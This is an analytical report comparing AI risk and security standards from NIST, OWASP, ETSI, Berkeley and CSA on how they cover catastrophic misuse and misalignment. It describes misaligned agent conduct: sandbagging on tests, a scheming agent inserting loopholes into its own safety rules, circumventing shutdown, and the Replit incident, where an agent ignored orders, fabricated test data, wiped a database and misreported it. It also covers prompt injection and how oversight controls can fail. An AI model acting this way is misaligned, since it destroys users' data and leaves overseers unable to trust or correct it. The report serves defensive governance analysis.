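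NIST's framework also states that when an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks sufficiently. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this instruction from page 8 of version 1.0. The passage's examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant impacts, severe harms already under way, and the presence of catastrophic risks. The instruction applies whatever the cause of the risk, so it covers both misuse and misalignment. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable instruction.

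The instruction is weak in practice, partly because the framework is voluntary. NIST also does not define a catastrophic risk there or specify how likely one must be before it counts as present, and it states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. If two developers both put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, the more cautious one could stop, the other could continue, and both could claim to follow the framework.

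Dhiman reports that Version 1.0 was under revision in mid-2026 and that it remained in force after January 2025, when the White House rescinded the executive order that had promoted it. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a critical-infrastructure version. The page's title reflects a recent executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST has also been changing document numbers. For example, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) presents for comment a November 2026 draft that continues the old AI 100-2 series as SP 2400-102.

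### Weapons in the generative AI profile

NIST published a companion to the framework, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests more than two hundred actions, sorted under the four functions. One of the risks is easier access to dangerous information about CBRN weapons or to the ability to design them. The suggested actions for developers of highly capable models include having a test plan and a response policy before development starts, and checking periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities.

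NIST AI 600-1 is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor checking whether a company had followed it could ask specifically for the test plan. However, NIST sets no capability level at which the company must act on the test results, so the company's response policy could require only a meeting to discuss them.

None of the profile's twelve risks is misalignment or loss of control. The closest is "human-AI configuration", which mostly concerns people who trust a system too much or treat it as a person. Writing in mid-2026, Dhiman still treats the profile as the current companion to the framework.

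### Misuse and the evasion of human control in AI 800-1

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025) covers catastrophic misuse in more detail than any other document in this group. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for the companies that first develop large general-purpose models. It addresses the risk that people will deliberately use these models to harm public safety or national security. One appendix applies the guidance to chemical and biological weapons and another to cyberattacks.

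The work starts before training, when the developer looks at similar models already in use, forecasts what the new one will be able to do, and writes threat profiles. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, what harm could result, the chain of tasks leading to that harm, and how much the model would help with each task. The developer then estimates likelihood and impact. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what the same person could do with existing tools. For example, a model adds little risk by explaining a poison that chemistry textbooks already describe.

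After that the developer plans its safeguards, protects the model from theft, and tests it. NIST recommends that red teams, who play the part of attackers, get at least as much information as a real attacker would. The developer should consider the testers' independence from the company when choosing them. If they have less time or skill than a plausible attacker, the developer should make their task easier or allow for the difference when interpreting the results. NIST also recommends that, if safety depends on keeping a model secret, the developer build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

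NIST acknowledges that this has limits. Safeguards are often brittle, and a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply when an adversary rephrases it. There are few methods for judging whether a safeguard would be adequate in real conditions, which are hard to imitate because a realistic test of a weapons project would itself be dangerous.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on the first draft and asked NIST to recommend that developers of the most capable models adopt safety frameworks. They also asked for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and for guidance on monitoring AI agents after release. In the second draft, NIST does ask developers to match safeguards to anticipated capabilities, which is the basic idea of a safety framework,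 but it lets each organisation do so according to its own tolerance for risk.

To define the models its draft covers, NIST quotes an executive order that the White House later rescinded. The order gives three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model could therefore fall under the guidance because it can deceive its overseers. But the guidance concerns deliberate misuse, and a note excludes accidental harms to public safety. Every threat profile starts with a person or group who might misuse the model, so a developer could write one about a criminal who uses a deceptive model, but not about a model that deceives its overseers unprompted.

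That second draft dates from January 2025. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened a draft on a related subject, SP 2400-801, to comments from November 2026 until 22 February. The new draft covers the measurement of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system. Any estimate of marginal risk needs this measurement.

NIST has begun to address uninstructed behaviour in other documents. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes actions that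 result from prompt injection, which count as instructed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the agency's general incident response guide as future work, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. These documents mostly help once something has gone wrong or is about to, but NIST could still reuse the definition of a control incident in its revised framework.

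### What the Berkeley profiles add

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have written two sets of guidance, called profiles, that follow NIST's four functions and add what the researchers think developers of advanced AI need. These additions show where specialists in severe risk found too little in the base framework.

The profile for general-purpose models places most of its additions under existing NIST outcomes. Where NIST expects an organisation to identify the likelihood and size of each impact, Barrett and colleagues add a list of factors that could make the harm severe or catastrophic, including help with CBRN weapons, the ability to manipulate or deceive people, and loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world. They warn of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can during a test for dangerous capabilities.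 They also expect developers to track badly specified objectives even when nobody can yet measure them.

Barrett and colleagues designate some steps as the minimum for anyone who uses their profile. Developers should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and the profile quotes NIST's passage about ceasing development in this step. Developers should also review the high-priority steps again before going ahead with each major decision to train or release a model. The suggested ways to reduce risk include independent audits and increasing a model's scale in stages. A developer that followed all this would have a documented point at which to stop, which NIST's base text recommends but doesn't explain how to set.

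The second profile, from February 2026, covers AI agents. PPC Land (2026) describes a 67-page document that ranks agents on six levels of autonomy, from direct human control to systems that users only observe, and calls for emergency shutdown and full activity logs at the top two. Its longest section on reducing risk covers loss of control. In one example, a scheming agent helps draft its own safety rules and quietly promotes wording with loopholes. When people cannot follow an agent's reasoning well enough, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and containing it from outside. It also recommends that organisations prevent agents from circumventing a shutdown. TS 8200 leaves readers to work out how to handle such uncooperative systems.

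An addition in a profile does not by itself prove that the original text has a gap, because any profile is more detailed than the text it elaborates. The Berkeley researchers fitted sandbagging and badly specified objectives under the existing Map and Measure functions without adding a fifth, which suggests that NIST's structure is sound for this purpose. But the base text does not list looking for either problem as an outcome, so a team that has never heard of sandbagging can complete every step and trust its test results.

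The Berkeley guidance has two limits that more detail would not remove. According to PPC Land, the profile for agents acknowledges that methods for measuring deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in tests while having other aims, remain underdeveloped. A university research centre also cannot require anyone to follow the profile, despite PPC Land's use of the word "mandates", and nobody certifies compliance with it.

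### Scores on the coverage scale

An organisation cannot be certified against any of the documents here that directly name catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Each group of four answers in the table follows the order of the coverage scale: whether the risk is named, whether a control is required, whether the control's effect is independently tested, and whether failure has a consequence.

| Document | Catastrophic misuse | Misalignment |
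|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | No, no, no, no | No, no, no, no |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No, no, no, no | No, no, no, no |
| HITRUST AI security certification | No, no, no, no | Partly, partly, no, partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, partly, no, partly | No, partly, no, partly |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No, no, no, no | No, no, no, no |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | No, no, no, no | Partly, partly, no, no |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Partly, partly, no, no | Partly, partly, no, no |
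| NIST AI 600-1 | Yes, partly, no, no | No, no, no, no |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Yes, partly, partly, no | No, no, no, no |
| Berkeley profiles | Yes, partly, partly, no | Yes, partly, partly, no |

The scores for ISO/IEC 42001 are the most debatable. "Partly" seems fairer than "no" for the second and fourth tests because the standard requires the company to consider consequences for society and treat any unacceptable risks it finds, and the certifier can act if it doesn't. The same reasoning doesn't apply to SOC 2, whose criteria concern the company's commitments to its customers. A stricter reader could still answer "no" throughout for ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can pass without considering either risk.

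NIST's framework gets "partly" for naming the risks because "catastrophic risks" could mean either of those risks or some other kind of failure. It gets "no" for independent testing because, although it recommends regular assessment by people who did not build the system, it allows them to be the organisation's own staff. AI 800-1 and the Berkeley profiles do slightly better because of their recommendations on independent red teams and audits.

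A developer could copy the Berkeley list of severe risks into its ISO/IEC 42001 risk register. Its auditors would then have to ask what it had done about sandbagging and loss of control. But they would still be checking the company's procedures and records, and the company could meet the standard without letting any outsider test the model.

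## Threat lists and technical security standards, and whether they treat the AI system itself as a threat

ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies decide which risks to consider, so they need a starting point for their risk registers. Security specialists publish lists of threats to AI systems for this purpose, and standards bodies turn similar material into technical standards. Both are more specific than a management-system standard, so a reader can check whether they cover an AI system that does damage when nobody is attacking it.

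### Threat modelling without an attacker

To build a threat model, security teams usually name an attacker, trace the attacker's route, find the weakness it exploits, identify the asset at stake and choose a control. For a payroll system, the attacker might be a thief and the route a fake login page emailed to staff. The weakness is that a password alone opens the system, and the asset is the staff's bank details. The control could be a second login step, such as a code on a phone.

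The same steps work badly for a misaligned agent. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary, describes an agent told to minimise costs that deletes a company's production backups because that saves the most money. The asset is obvious, but the team cannot name an attacker, since nobody wanted the backups gone. It also has no break-in to trace, because the agent already holds valid credentials. The weakness is partly the permission to delete backups, which a security team can remove, and partly an objective that counts costs but ignores recovery, which a security review may never examine. A team that works through the steps in order could give up at the first one and never reach the control that would have helped.

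One fix is to treat the agent as the attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats". The comparison is useful because a rogue agent, like a dishonest employee, has valid credentials. But companies rely on references, contracts and the threat of dismissal to keep employees honest, and none of these works on a model. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so unlike employees, who differ from one another, they may fail at around the same time.

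Security practice has always covered more than attackers, though. NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment lists four kinds of threat source: adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. "Accidental" refers to people's mistakes and "structural" to equipment or software that fails. A misaligned agent fits best under "structural", but only imperfectly, because the agent that deleted the backups was doing its job efficiently rather than breaking down like a worn-out disk.

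Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson by another security vendor, compares the problem to the Knight Capital incident of 2012. After a deployment error, one of the firm's servers ran trading code from 2003, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. No attacker was involved, and a permission check would have passed every trade because all of them were authorised. The cause was ordinary software rather than anything a model had learned, but checking an AI system's permissions likewise does not establish whether it is still doing the work they were granted for.

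### Excessive agency in OWASP's list for LLM applications

OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 security risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third, up from sixth in the 2025 edition. Excessive agency is the entry most relevant to misalignment. No entry covers catastrophic misuse, such as a customer using a working model to build a weapon.

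OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The common triggers are prompt injection by an attacker and hallucination, where the model invents something false, perhaps because of a badly written but harmless prompt. The entry does not mention a model with aims of its own.

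OWASP places the root cause in the application around the model and divides it into three parts:

- Excessive functionality: an agent that needs to read documents has a tool that can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the tool connects to a database with an account that can change and delete records, although the task only requires reading.
- Excessive autonomy: the application deletes a user's files without asking the user to confirm.

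OWASP recommends that developers give the agent as few tools as possible, with the narrowest functions and permissions, and require a person to approve high-impact actions. The database or mail server, rather than the model, should check whether an action is allowed. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits on actions, but says that these only reduce the damage.

This is a good way to write a control for misalignment, because the developer doesn't have to predict why the model will go wrong. Its weak point is the word "malfunction", because developers who think only about malfunctions may block one way of causing harm and leave another available. If a hallucinating agent tries to delete a table and lacks the permission, it will probably get an error message and move on. But an agent working towards a goal may try something else, such as overwriting the records with blanks, if it has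 permission to edit them.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees that agency is the problem. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, quotes him as arguing that an AI system needs enough agency to repair its own faults and that restricting it will leave organisations less secure. He would put the effort into sensing failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That may be right for faults a system can recover from, but it does little for a company that has lost its only copy of its data. It also assumes that the system making the repairs is working towards the same result as the company.

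### Rogue agents in OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025, with more than a hundred contributors. Most entries describe threats that start with an attacker, such as hijacking the agent's goal or poisoning its memory. The tenth entry is "Rogue Agents" (ASI10). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain this entry as a response to agents that had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

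The definitions of rogue agents are less clear about the cause. Snyk's lesson defines them as "malicious or compromised" agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope, and a summary in Sotiropoulos's slides uses the same two adjectives. The agent that deleted the backups was neither, so it doesn't fit that definition. But another of Sotiropoulos's slides uses "misaligned or compromised" and lists behavioural drift as a cause, alongside repeated injections and compromised components. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* uses "drifting or being compromised".

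These versions are compatible if the entry concerns what an agent does once it has started to diverge, whatever the cause, as PointGuard and Snyk both explain. PointGuard's patterns include scheming, where an agent appears to comply while pursuing a hidden objective, and reward hacking, where it games the measure of its success, so ASI10 does include misalignment. But an engineer who reads only "malicious or compromised" might look only for hacked agents.

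Sotiropoulos is wary of reading too much into the behaviour. On one slide, he writes that deceptive behaviours are "not a Terminator movie" and links them to training's emphasis on supplying an answer. On that view, the cause is a flaw in training rather than a plan. Either way, a false report of what the agent did will mislead the company's staff.

Velida, in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, quotes several of OWASP's mitigation guidelines while applying them to a small health-data assistant:

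- Keep signed logs that nobody can alter.
- Run agents in restricted environments, separated into zones with rules about who may communicate with whom.
- Use monitoring, including "watchdog" agents that check other agents.
- Have a way to switch an agent off, revoke its credentials and quarantine it for examination.

Velida's application suggests which of these are easy. The assistant has twelve tools, all of which can only read data, so it cannot delete anything even if it misbehaves. It has its own identity, which Velida can disable within seconds without taking down the rest of the service. The monitoring is less complete. The application records which tools the assistant calls but raises no alarm. Velida only proposes a rule that would flag more than five calls in a turn, when one to three is normal, and this rule would miss an agent that did harm with two calls.

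More ambitiously, Snyk suggests writing down the agent's purpose in a manifest that software can enforce. For an agent that indexes documents, the manifest would list the approved repositories, and the surrounding system would reject a request for any document outside them, even if the agent had permission to read it. Snyk concedes that this practice is still immature. It also notes that a watchdog agent can itself drift, and recommends giving it a narrow task and no power except to raise an alert.

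OWASP's lists are voluntary guidance. Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an Adoption Challenge that offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the agentic list into practice.

### Google's "rogue actions" and MITRE ATLAS

Google's *Focus on Agents* extends the risk map of the company's Secure AI Framework to systems that act on their own. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as two key risks for agents. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* describes a rogue action as an operation "not aligned with the user's intent", which can arise by accident, for example when the model hallucinates. This describes misalignment in the broad sense, although Google treats accidental rogue actions as errors, not as the pursuit of an aim.

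Google bases its mitigations on three principles: an agent should have a human controller, its powers should be limited, and people should be able to observe its plans and actions. Díaz and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, combining fixed rules outside the model with defences that rely on a model's judgement. The fixed rules are more reliable against misalignment because a second model used as a defence might make the same mistakes as the first.

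The self-assessment is less balanced than the definition. One question covers both causes, asking whether the agent has guardrails against "accidental or malicious misuse" of data and systems. But the question about testing concerns prompt injection, so a developer can truthfully answer yes without ever having tested whether the agent takes unrequested actions during ordinary work.

MITRE ATLAS is narrower, because every threat in it comes from an attacker. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains it as a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. The tactics follow the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance and first access to the final impact. ATLAS does list mitigations that would restrain a misaligned agent, such as human approval of its actions and tighter permissions for its tools, but it presents them as defences against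 attacks.

Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4*, a security vendor's analysis, points out that accidental risk often comes from a weakness rather than from an ATLAS attack technique or an OWASP vulnerability. It prefers classifications that record who caused a harm and whether they intended it. The point about ATLAS is fair, though it is hardly a fault in a catalogue of attacks. The difficulty arises when a company treats ATLAS as a complete list of what could go wrong. (The point about OWASP is weaker now that OWASP has published ASI10.)

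A critic in Scientific American objects to calling AI agents "rogue". The critic discusses incidents in which people built agents to find software exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments, and argues that the agents did what people asked. On this view, the word "rogue" hides the human decisions behind the harm. This is a useful warning for people who write threat models, because saying "the agent went rogue" can excuse whoever granted the permissions. The argument supports OWASP's approach, which treats excessive agency as a problem with the application. But it doesn't explain cases where the agent did something its user had expressly forbidden.

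### The technical standards

Five documents from standards bodies and NIST deal specifically with the security of AI systems. At the start of 2026, only ETSI's was available as a finished text.

| Document | Status | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, dated December 2025 | Baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI |
| prEN 18282 | Draft European Standard | Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, to support the EU AI Act |
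| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft International Standard in 2025 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems and compromises of them |
| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025; a fuller draft planned for 2026 | Securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI |
| NIST's control overlays for AI systems | Concept paper, August 2025; overlays in development | Selections of existing NIST controls for particular uses of AI |

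ETSI EN 304 223 is based on a UK government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, with "shall" marking requirements and "should" marking recommendations. Most of the threats it covers are attacks, such as data poisoning. But developers must also design systems to withstand unexpected inputs and the failure of the AI system itself, and operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time. These provisions can apply to problems caused by errors as well as attacks, though the standard's examples of what might change a system's behaviour are data drift and poisoning. It does not mention aims that a model acquired in training. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the guide to implementing the UK code, says that an addendum on agents is in progress.

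The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, takes its scope from the AI Act, which covers attacks and internal faults in separate paragraphs. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Article 15(4), on robustness, covers errors and faults inside the system, and a different draft standard supports it. If an agent deletes a database because of a hidden instruction, prEN 18282 applies. If it does so unprompted, the deletion looks like a robustness failure, and the experts in access control will have worked on prEN 18282 rather than the robustness standard.

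The title of ISO/IEC 27090 similarly limits it to "security threats and compromises". It explains how to detect and reduce threats such as poisoning, evasion (inputs that make a model give a wrong answer) and model theft. It is guidance, so auditors cannot certify compliance with it.

NIST's two documents could cover misalignment more easily because of the frameworks they build on. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. One of its three parts deals with misuse, but only by helping likely victims, such as hospitals, prepare for attackers who use AI. It doesn't cover what a developer's model should refuse. The overlays draw on SP 800-53, the control catalogue that US federal agencies use. NIST wrote that catalogue for human error and structural failure as well as hostile attack, so an overlay need not be limited to attackers. Two of the five planned overlays concern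 AI agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. NIST could include misaligned behaviour in these by adding a sentence to an existing control.

### One deleted database, two causes

Every night, a software company uses an agent to merge duplicate entries and archive old ones in a customer's database. One morning, the customer's records are gone.

In the first version of the story, an attacker caused it. Sotiropoulos gives a similar example, in which a tool accepts vague commands such as "clean old items" and an attacker's crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. In the story, the attacker could hide such input in a customer's support message, which the agent reads while merging two entries.

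The second version, in which nobody tampered with anything, resembles a July 2025 incident involving a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a register of agent incidents, the agent was told to leave the code alone but disregarded its orders 11 times, made up test data and wiped a live production database. Sotiropoulos uses the incident as his example of a rogue agent. He says the agent invented a maintenance task for itself, then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

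OWASP's entry on excessive agency and ETSI EN 304 223 both contain controls that bear on the two cases.

| Control | OWASP, excessive agency | ETSI EN 304 223 | After an injection | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Recommended | Required | Prevents deletion | Prevents deletion |
| Approval before risky actions | Recommended | Human oversight recommended | Can prevent it | Can prevent it |
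| Logging | Recommended, to limit damage | Required | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards |
| Input filtering | Recommended | Required | May prevent it | No effect |

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs for its task. The nightly job involves merging and archiving, so the agent's database account doesn't need the right to delete the table. If the account lacks that right, the database refuses a command to delete the table, whether the command originated in a support message or with the model. An instruction is a poor substitute, since Replit's agent violated one its user had given. But least privilege can't prevent all damage here, because merging two entries means removing one of them. The agent therefore needs some power to destroy data, and it could still merge thousands of unrelated records.

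An approval step can catch that by holding any change to more than, say, fifty records until an employee agrees. The employee needs to see the actual list of records, because the agent's summary might read "removing old duplicates" in both cases. A separate entry in OWASP's agentic list, on human-agent trust, covers people who approve harmful actions because an agent gave a confident explanation. Approval also becomes less reliable with repetition, because somebody who has clicked "yes" on two hundred harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

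Logs let the company work out what happened, though they don't restore the deleted records. The database itself should write them, since the agent may report its actions falsely. With full logs, investigators would find the hostile support message in the first case and routine overnight work ending in a deletion in the second.

Input filtering could help only in the first case, where a filter that searches incoming text for hidden instructions might remove the attacker's message before the agent reads it. In the second case, the filter has nothing to remove, so the database would still disappear even if the filter worked perfectly. A company that spent most of its budget on filters would be well defended against the first cause, but that spending would not protect it from the second.

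Backups help in both cases too. Under EN 304 223, operators should be able to restore a system to a known good state, and Replit responded to its incident by adding backups and a one-click restore. The company has to keep the backups out of the agent's reach. Otherwise it may lose both the original data and the backups, particularly if the agent is also supposed to save on storage.

These controls limit what the agent can do. To learn how likely the agent is to attempt a deletion, the company would have to run it on copies of the database for many nights and count its attempts. Neither OWASP's entry nor the ETSI standard specifies such a test.

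### Scores for the published documents

The answers again follow the order of the coverage scale's four tests. The four drafts are too unsettled to score.

| Document | Catastrophic misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | No, no, no, no | Partly, partly, no, no |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | No, no, no, no | Yes, partly, no, no |
| Google's Secure AI Framework | No, no, no, no | Yes, partly, no, no |
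| MITRE ATLAS | No, no, no, no | No, no, no, no |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, no, no, no | Partly, partly, no, no |

ETSI's second "partly" is the hardest rating to decide. The standard firmly requires least privilege and treats system failure as something to design for, so the help it gives is more than accidental. But a company could meet the least-privilege requirement after considering only crashes and attackers. ETSI also recommends independent testers for security testing, but they could test whether an agent resists injection without testing how it behaves unprompted.

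### Studies that count gaps and incidents

Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure such omissions in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). They audited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 security concerns and devised four measures, including one for how severe the concerns are and one for how many a document leaves open. By their count, NIST's framework fails to address about 69 percent of those risks, and the UK toolkit leaves 80 percent of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

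Those percentages depend on which concerns the researchers listed and how they scored them. A framework that deliberately leaves methods to the organisation will score poorly, even if the organisation chooses its methods well. The study also predates ETSI EN 304 223 and does not score misalignment separately, so it does not show how much of that risk the technical standards omit.

For its 2026 list of LLM risks, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. Its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The incident data made up a quarter of each entry's ranking, and a vote of practitioners made up the rest. The incident data and the vote sometimes differed widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made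 the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach a public database.

Severe loss of control would also have few recorded incidents, but that is because it may not have happened yet. It could still make the list under OWASP's method, but only if enough practitioners voted for it.

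## The Cloud Security Alliance's controls, certification and planned Catastrophic Risk Annex

Companies cannot be certified against OWASP's list of LLM risks or MITRE's catalogue of attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) runs a certification programme based on its own catalogue of AI controls, and is preparing an annex on catastrophic risk, due in December 2027. If CSA finishes the annex as planned, companies could earn a public registry entry for their controls against loss of human oversight, which none of the certificates described so far offers.

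### The AI Controls Matrix

CSA's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 domains, first released in July 2025. It extends CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so much of it deals with ordinary cloud security. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists 21 control titles on encryption and its keys, 15 on data centres, and 13 on the security of the AI model itself.

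CSA released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026, with 247 controls and a questionnaire of 320 questions. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) treats the accompanying audit and assessment materials as more important than the four added controls. That seems right, because many controls are so brief that a company learns what they require only from the audit guidelines.

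CSA divides responsibility for the controls among five roles. When a bank buys an AI agent for customer service, the bank is the AI customer and the company that built the agent is the application provider. The other three roles are the model provider, the cloud provider and the "orchestrated service provider", which runs the platform connecting the model to other software. Each role has its own audit guidelines. This division suits misalignment fairly well, because the bank can limit what the agent may do to its accounts, but only the model provider can change the model's training.

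The domains closest to alignment are Model Security and Governance, Risk and Compliance. Model Security mostly concerns attacks and theft. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, says it covers model poisoning, prompt injection, unauthorised access and the protection of model weights, among other subjects. Two of the domain's control titles, "Model Continuous Monitoring" and "Model Failure", could also apply without an attacker. The governance domain includes controls on impact assessment, explainability, an ethics committee and human supervision. None of the 243 control titles in version 1.0.3 mentions misalignment, loss of control or weapons.

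Bregkou, a research analyst at CSA, also compares the matrix with other frameworks, control by control. Only 5 of the 247 controls have no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, while 110 have none in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile. She attributes the NIST figure to infrastructure security, which NIST covers in other documents. But the comparison counts only what the matrix has and the other frameworks lack, so it would not reveal a risk that NIST covers and CSA omits. For example, NIST suggests in its profile that developers check highly capable models for CBRN capabilities. If the matrix had no CBRN control, Bregkou's totals would not show it.

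### Human oversight and agents in the matrix

The control most relevant to loss of control is Human Supervision (GRC-15). Organisations must have processes and technical measures to "ensure human oversight and control of the AI system", in line with regulation and their own risk management. CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* divides the audit into six steps. The auditor checks that the provider has defined the measures, that they comply with regulation and industry practice, and that they follow a risk-based approach. The auditor then checks that the responsible staff have implemented the measures over the system's whole life, monitor them against metrics, and review them periodically.

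A model provider whose agent has a stop button could probably satisfy all six steps with a written procedure, a named owner, release records that mention the button, and a monthly figure for how quickly staff respond to alerts. None of the steps requires an auditor to see somebody press the button, although a thorough auditor would ask to. An audit could therefore miss a button that stops the agent's main process but leaves its background tasks running.

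CSA's control on the autonomy of agents (AIS-11) reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." Under CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors should verify that a company using agents built by others has a policy on agents, trains its employees, and approves each agent-enabled tool based on a documented risk assessment. They should also check that the company monitors these tools for "policy violations, inappropriate actions, or unexpected behaviors" and requires its suppliers to document what the agents can do.

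The monitoring step applies to an agent that misbehaves on its own as well as to one that an attacker has hijacked. But the customer decides where to set the boundary on what the agent may do. A hospital that lets a scheduling agent propose changes to the list of operations has established a boundary, and so has one that lets the agent cancel operations without asking anyone.

The Output Validation control (AIS-10) is more demanding. An organisation must validate, filter, modify or block output as necessary, looking for adversarial patterns, failure patterns and "unwanted behaviour" as its own policies define it. For AI customers, the auditor must confirm that the checks address excessive agency. The customer must also test the checks with regular red-team exercises and act on the findings, although it may run the exercises itself and may choose easy ones.

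The main control on misuse is Acceptable Use of the AI Service (GRC-09), under which organisations should define, document and enforce a policy. The audit steps for model providers are weaker, covering the policy's content, whether users know about it, and whether somebody reviews it each year. A provider could therefore pass these steps by banning weapons development in one sentence, without measuring how much its model helps someone who ignores the ban.

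The AI Impact Assessment control (GRC-10), like the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, lets the auditor raise severe harm, and the provider writes the criteria in both cases. The auditor also verifies that model providers build the assessment into pre-training, fine-tuning, release and later monitoring.

### STAR for AI and its public registry

In October 2025, CSA extended STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), its certification programme for cloud services, to AI. Participating companies appear in the STAR Registry, a public website where buyers can read each supplier's assurance information.

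For Level 1, a company fills in the AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ), which follows the matrix, and publishes its answers. CSA describes this as an entry-level tier of standardised disclosure. A company can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service that assesses their quality and awards a badge. No outside auditor checks the controls at work in either version, but the published answers are still useful. A buyer can compare how two suppliers describe their limits on agents, and a company that describes a limit it doesn't have has made a false public statement.

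According to CSA (2025), Level 2 began on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first organisations to achieve it. CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) sets out the original conditions. A company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, a completed AI-CAIQ, and a score from Valid-AI-ted. It could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and gave a plan and a date for closing them.

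That first version combined evidence of very different strength. The accredited certifier had audited the company's management system, but the answers about specific AI controls came from the company itself and were scored by software. A buyer who saw "Level 2" could easily have assumed the certifier had checked both.

CSA tightened its certification rules in March 2026 with *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026). Certification bodies now have to assess companies against the AI Controls Matrix as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. These requirements supplement ISO/IEC 27006-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, which already govern the bodies that carry out those audits. Under CSA's *Submission Guide* (2026), released in October, the auditor responsible for the certification must also submit the result to the registry, so a company can no longer upload its own certificate.

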